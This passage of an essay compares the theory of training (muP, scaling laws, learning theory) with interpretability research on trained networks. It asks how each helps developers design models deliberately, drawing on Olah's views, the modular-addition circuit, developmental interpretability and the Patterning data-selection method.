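Secrecy makes every estimate in this area less certain, since it could hide gains from theory of training as easily as gains from knowledge of circuits. But Sharkey and colleagues report that developers generally manage without understanding their models' internals, so unpublished work is unlikely to reverse the ranking.

### Theory that produced no gain

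The comparison has favored theory of training in one important way, because the examples used for it, muP and scaling laws, are its successes. Most theory of deep learning has not led to a better model.

Classical learning theory is the best-known disappointment. It tried to explain why a model that fits its training examples also works on new ones. A typical result limits the difference between the error rates on training and test data to roughly

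$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how flexible the model is. For neural networks, $d$ is usually at least as large as the number of weights. With 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training images, the limit is about 5.7. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the result says nothing about such a network.

A tighter calculation of the same kind would not have solved the problem. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on images with randomly assigned labels, and the networks memorized nearly all of them. A network that flexible could in principle memorize real labels too and fail completely on new images. Yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on real labels. Explaining this therefore requires something besides the network's flexibility, such as the nature of the data or the kinds of solution that gradient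 descent tends to find.

Anyone who followed the classical advice would have kept networks small to avoid overfitting, but larger ones soon did much better. The theory also addressed the wrong quantity for language models, the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text. That gap is very small because a model that reads most of its text only once has little opportunity to memorize it. Developers mainly needed to know how fast both losses would fall with more compute.

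The neural tangent kernel limit is a more recent example. Theorists proved a great deal about networks in this limit, but much of real networks' ability comes from feature learning, which the limit leaves out. The work was still useful because Yang and Hu's search for rules that avoid the limit led to muP.

A fair comparison would divide each field's gains by the effort put into it, including work on theorems and circuits that led nowhere. Nobody has attempted this. Theory of training would probably have a much smaller lead by that measure, because researchers have worked on learning theory for so long. That history also shows that a field can go decades without practical results before it finds the right quantity to study.

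## What each kind of understanding lets people design

Making training more efficient gives developers little additional control over what they build. With a perfect scaling law, a developer could predict a model's loss but would still discover most of its behavior by talking to it. Designability is how far builders can specify a system's properties in advance and reliably obtain them. It requires being able to predict the result of a training run before paying for it, specify what the system will and will not do, and change one property without disturbing the others.

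| | Theory of training | Knowledge of trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a run | Good for average loss and the best settings, poor for particular skills | Small recall tests can rule out an architecture |
| Specifying behavior | Almost nothing | Developers can reward or discourage known features, without guarantees |
| Changing one property | Rarely possible, since most settings affect everything | Sometimes possible, often with side effects |

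Theory of training is clearly ahead of knowledge of trained circuits only on prediction. Simon and colleagues compare its study of hyperparameters to the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a pipe's diameter and the speed, density and viscosity of the fluid in it. Engineers use the number to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, even though calculating a turbulent flow in full is extremely difficult. Similarly, a developer can use muP to predict which learning rate will suit a wide network, but muP gives no information about what the network will compute.

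Knowledge of features brings developers closer to specifying behavior, since they can at least choose to reward truthfulness. But the Gemma model that Goodfire trained still made most of its usual errors without the probes, and steering a model away from evil answers also suppressed a harmless habit.

### Olah's bet on deliberate design

In 2019 Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, hoped that interpretability research would change how people build AI. Evan Hubinger recorded his reasoning in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Machine learning researchers mostly made progress by trying many techniques and keeping whatever improved a benchmark. With much better interpretability tools, they could design systems deliberately, by understanding why their models work and how to improve them. They would also know more about how their models fail.

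Olah expected a larger benefit that is harder to see. If partly understanding a model became normal, the parts that nobody understood would start to look alarming. Similarly, someone who has only seen bridges built by piling up wood might not realize what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after watching an engineer analyze a bridge's structure, they would find a bridge without such an analysis alarming.

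One objection is that better design would also speed up AI capabilities. Olah argued that this depends mainly on whether design based on interpretability can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. If it can, capabilities advance faster, but the field also moves toward deliberate design, which should help considerably with alignment. If it can't, neither happens, and interpretability is still useful for auditing models. Olah expected the benefits to outweigh the harm.

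In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah confirmed the summary and called existing methods and architecture search "formidable competitors". Interpretability was so far behind them that Olah expected it to pay off in other ways well before it accelerated capabilities. Raemon worried about a middle case in which opaque methods never reach general intelligence, but moderately well-understood designs do, without being reliable enough to align. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably do so too. Rohin Shah added that in most engineering, understanding a system makes it more likely to do what its builders want, and that Raemon's case requires extra assumptions about the current state of the field.

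So far, no interpretability-based design method competes with automated search, in which AI agents can run thousands of small experiments without understanding any circuit. Under the wager, the acceleration and the safety benefit were also supposed to arrive together, but the learned offset for attention sinks only improved efficiency. Deliberate design in Olah's sense would take a long series of such successes, enough to change what developers expect to know before they train a model.

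### Does design require writing the model by hand?

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, set a much higher standard in a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, published as *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. Bushnaq said people will know they understand the algorithms in a language model when they can write a Python program that does the same task decently without being trained. Matching GPT-2's writing with such a program would be a fair test, and nobody is close to passing it.

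Bushnaq thinks this is possible because networks work on text they have never seen. If someone fitted a polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, about as many as GPT-3 has parameters, to text from the internet, it would in effect be a lookup table and would fail on anything new. GPT-3 handles new text, so Bushnaq infers that it runs an algorithm with a much shorter description than its weights. This is a good argument that a shorter description exists, but a description a thousand times shorter would still contain 175 million numbers. Olah, who also believed that people could turn networks into readable code, thought the result might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

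Segerie doubted that people could do it at all. The account of how GPT-2 small chooses between "John" and "Mary" is long and incomplete, even though it covers one narrow task. Researchers who looked inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, found human chess concepts but no new ones. Segerie thought it would be easier to write such a system from scratch than to reverse-engineer one. Segerie also thought a readable version of a very capable model would be dangerous because people could optimize each part. Bushnaq agreed that most reverse engineering so far is unconvincing, and compared asking what each neuron means to looking for a laptop's web browser in single transistors of its processor.

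*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* gives a rough measure of how much current tools miss. Researchers can replace one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, so that the model has to run on the features the autoencoder found. According to Bushnaq, the model then usually predicts text no better than one trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth, for a 16-million-feature autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4.

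Published scores can hide this loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, the reconstruction raises it to 3, and deleting the layer's activations raises it to 13. The reconstruction then scores 91%, because it recovers 10 of the 11 points that deletion adds. But under the corrected Chinchilla formula, reaching a loss of 2 takes about 35,000 times as much compute as reaching a loss of 3.

People have written very small transformers by hand. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes choosing every weight of one in an evening, but the result only continues a simple sequence. *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* describes a more ambitious attempt at language and includes a guess that matching a trained transformer of similar size might take several person-years. Comparisons with trained models also tend to overstate how well the hand-written one does, because its programmer can notice a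 mistake on the test text and fix it.

Most design does not need this much understanding, and neither Chinchilla nor the learned offset needed it. Bushnaq's standard is more reasonable for guarantees about what a system will never do. If the known features account for only the performance achievable with a tenth of the compute, the unexplained part could produce the unwanted behavior. Even a hand-written program would not provide such a guarantee, since large programs regularly do things their programmers did not intend.

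### Why a known circuit is not a recipe

Bushnaq named one network that people have probably reverse-engineered correctly, a small transformer that Neel Nanda trained on modular addition, where the total starts again from zero after reaching a fixed number. If that number is 13, then $9 + 7 = 3$.

The network's method is to turn numbers into angles. In a simplified version, each number is a point on a circle, with neighboring numbers $360/13 \approx 27.7$ degrees apart. Multiplying sines and cosines adds the angles, because

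$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is highest when $c$ lies at the combined angle:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{13}\right)$$

Each frequency $k$ is how many times the numbers 0 to 12 wind around the circle. The table gives the scores for $9+7$ with frequencies 1 and 5.

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
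|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 or 6 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 7 or 12 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 8 or 11 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 9 or 10 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer beats its neighbors by only 0.11. Adding frequency 5 widens the lead to 1.31.

This explanation is about as complete as one could want. Anyone who knows the formula can confirm that it gives the right answer for all 169 pairs of numbers, including pairs not in the training data. But it does not explain how to produce such a network. A network that memorized its training pairs would have the same low loss on them, and one cannot tell from the formula how much data, weight decay or training time a network needs to learn the circle instead of memorizing the table. Networks trained on this task can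 memorize first and switch to the general method much later, a delay known as grokking.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda said that the work started with a great effort to understand the finished network, and that what happened during training then "just fell out". Understanding a circuit can therefore help researchers explain the training run that produced it. Predicting the outcome of a new run is a different problem, because there is no finished network to study yet.

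The formula does not help much to improve the network either. A person could use it to choose good frequencies, since frequencies 1 and 5 give a lead of 1.31 while 1 and 2 give only 0.55. But a bigger lead does not make a trained network more accurate if it already gets every sum right, and a pocket calculator does the same job with far fewer operations. No calculator can replace circuits for language, but nobody has a formula for them that is anywhere near as complete.

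### A physics for interpretability's biology

A theory of how training leads to one solution rather than another would supply much of what the modular-addition formula leaves out. Simon and colleagues call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics," by analogy with the branches of physics that study motion. Their goals for it include greatly reducing hyperparameter tuning, providing tools for designing datasets, and giving AI safety rigorous foundations.

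They argue that interpretability needs such a theory as biology needs evolution. A biologist can describe an organ in detail, but its history often explains why it exists, and training may similarly explain why a circuit exists. Interpretability researchers could also use a mathematical theory to test assumptions they usually take for granted: that features are directions in a network's activations, that circuits sit in particular parts of the network, that each circuit matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are made of simpler ones.

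Bushnaq's example of a model that describes a thousand animals by 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, shows why these assumptions matter for design. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use the size attribute, perhaps for houses as well as animals. The elephant circuits look simple and the size circuits look tangled if researchers treat the animals as the model's features, and the reverse is true if they treat the attributes as the features. A developer who adjusted "size" to correct one behavior could change what the model does with every animal and every house.

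Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer important questions about meaning. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues distinguish a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning, where psychology covers a model's abilities, personality and goals. Learning mechanics is furthest from psychology, and they expect interpretability to connect the two.

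Theorists can explain at least one internal structure mathematically. When a network learns to sort images into classes, its last hidden layer tends to gather each class into a tight cluster, with the cluster centers spread as evenly as possible. With ten classes, the directions from the overall average to any two centers are about 96 degrees apart. Theorists later explained this arrangement, called neural collapse, as the one that minimizes cross-entropy loss with a little weight decay. The result is precise, but it applies equally to dogs, cats and trucks, and does not explain how the network recognizes any of them.

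Simon and colleagues also point to evidence that networks with different architectures, data and random starting weights often learn similar representations. If this holds widely, researchers who find a circuit in one model could reasonably expect to find a similar one in the next. But they caution that the apparent similarity depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

### Watching features and heads develop

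To connect the two kinds of understanding, researchers mainly need a way to predict which circuits a given dataset and training procedure will produce. They have started by recording when known structures appear.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features through the training of two Pythia models, one with 160 million parameters and one with 6.9 billion. They took 32 snapshots of each and trained a crosscoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, on all the snapshots at once. The crosscoder uses the same list of features for every snapshot but lets each feature's strength vary, so changes in strength across snapshots show how a feature develops.

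Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the loss fell quickly while the models learned mainly how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features appeared mostly after step 10,000, as one would expect if they depend on information about the previous token. More complex features also tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. A timetable like this would help a developer decide when to inspect a model or change its data. So far it comes from one family of models, and it does not explain why those features formed rather than others.

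Researchers in developmental interpretability try to connect such stages to the geometry of the loss. Their central measure is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes how precisely training has to set the weights. It is defined using the region of weight settings near a solution where the loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Halving $\epsilon$ shrinks the volume of this region by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$. For a loss of $w^2$, the region runs from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving $\epsilon$ shrinks it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. A second weight that affects the loss equally raises $\lambda$ to 1, and a weight that can vary without changing the loss adds nothing. A low coefficient therefore means a simple solution, whose weights can vary a lot without raising the loss much.

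Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured this over training for each head of a two-layer attention-only transformer. The heads' curves started out alike and then separated. Grouping the curves by shape alone sorted the heads into the same types researchers had identified by studying what the heads do. Heads that perform simple tasks, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low values, and heads that memorize common phrases ended with high ones.

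The method also revealed a previously unknown difference between two induction heads. They had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. The researchers switched off each head in turn and confirmed that this one mattered more for repeated patterns of punctuation and symbols. They caution that nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer, so they trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values.

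### Choosing data to grow a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, try to run this process in reverse by choosing training data that will produce a wanted internal structure. They first measure how the structure responds when each training example gets slightly more weight. If $\mu$ lists the measurements of structure, $h$ lists the weights on the examples, and $\chi$ is the table of responses, then for small changes

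$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the wanted change in structure.

Suppose a network could learn either of two solutions, one wanted and one unwanted. Each extra unit of weight on example A raises the complexity of the wanted solution by 3 and of the unwanted one by 1, while each extra unit on example B raises them by 1 and 3. To lower the wanted solution's complexity by 1 and raise the other's by 1, the developer reduces the weight on A by half a unit and increases the weight on B by half a unit.

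Complexity matters because Bayesian inference assigns a higher probability to the simpler of two solutions that fit the data equally well. The odds in favor of the simpler solution are roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ for $n$ examples, so with 10,000 examples a difference of 1/2 in the coefficient gives odds of 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet assume that ordinary training, which is not Bayesian inference, favors the same solutions. This assumption has some support but no general proof.

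Their first experiment targeted the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. Wang and Murfet used their measurements to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, which were largely ones that complete a phrase the text has already used. They then trained new models with those tokens weighted by zero, one, two or four in the loss, using four random starts for each weight. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form when the weight was zero. With a weight of four, they formed earlier and more strongly, and the models often had three of them, compared with one or sometimes two in normal training. The change was not perfectly selective, because removing the tokens also disturbed the models' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. A text search for repeated phrases would probably have found many of the same tokens.

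The second experiment is a better test because two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting each type of bracket. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

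Wang and Murfet measured 30 trained models and found two kinds of string that affected the two solutions differently. One kind is correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and the other has nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both solutions reject all of these strings, so adding them to the data doesn't directly indicate which solution is right. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 models on each version of the data.

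| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

As predicted, the "almost nested" strings made the nesting solution more complex and left the counting solution almost unchanged, and all 100 models learned to count. Wang and Murfet meant the "almost equal" strings to move the models toward nesting by making counting more complex. The strings did move the models toward nesting, but they made both solutions simpler, nesting more than counting. The formula holds only for very small changes in the data, which may be why it failed here.

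A developer who wanted models to check nesting would still get many that count. A much easier remedy in this task is to add strings like "))((" with the correct label. Patterning would be most useful when developers cannot produce or recognize the examples that separate a good solution from a bad one. But Wang and Murfet needed trained models of both kinds to make their measurements, so a developer would have to find the bad solution before steering training away from it. Measuring the responses also takes a lot of compute, even for networks this small.

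Developers can also fix part of a model's internal structure before training starts. Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model built to represent concepts people can understand. In *Scaling inherently interpretable language models*, the company reports that users can trace an output to concepts and training data, then correct the behavior by adjusting a concept without retraining. It describes the model as competitive with open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. If outside tests confirm these results, developers could get some selective control without predicting circuits, although naming the concepts a model uses does not determine how it computes them.
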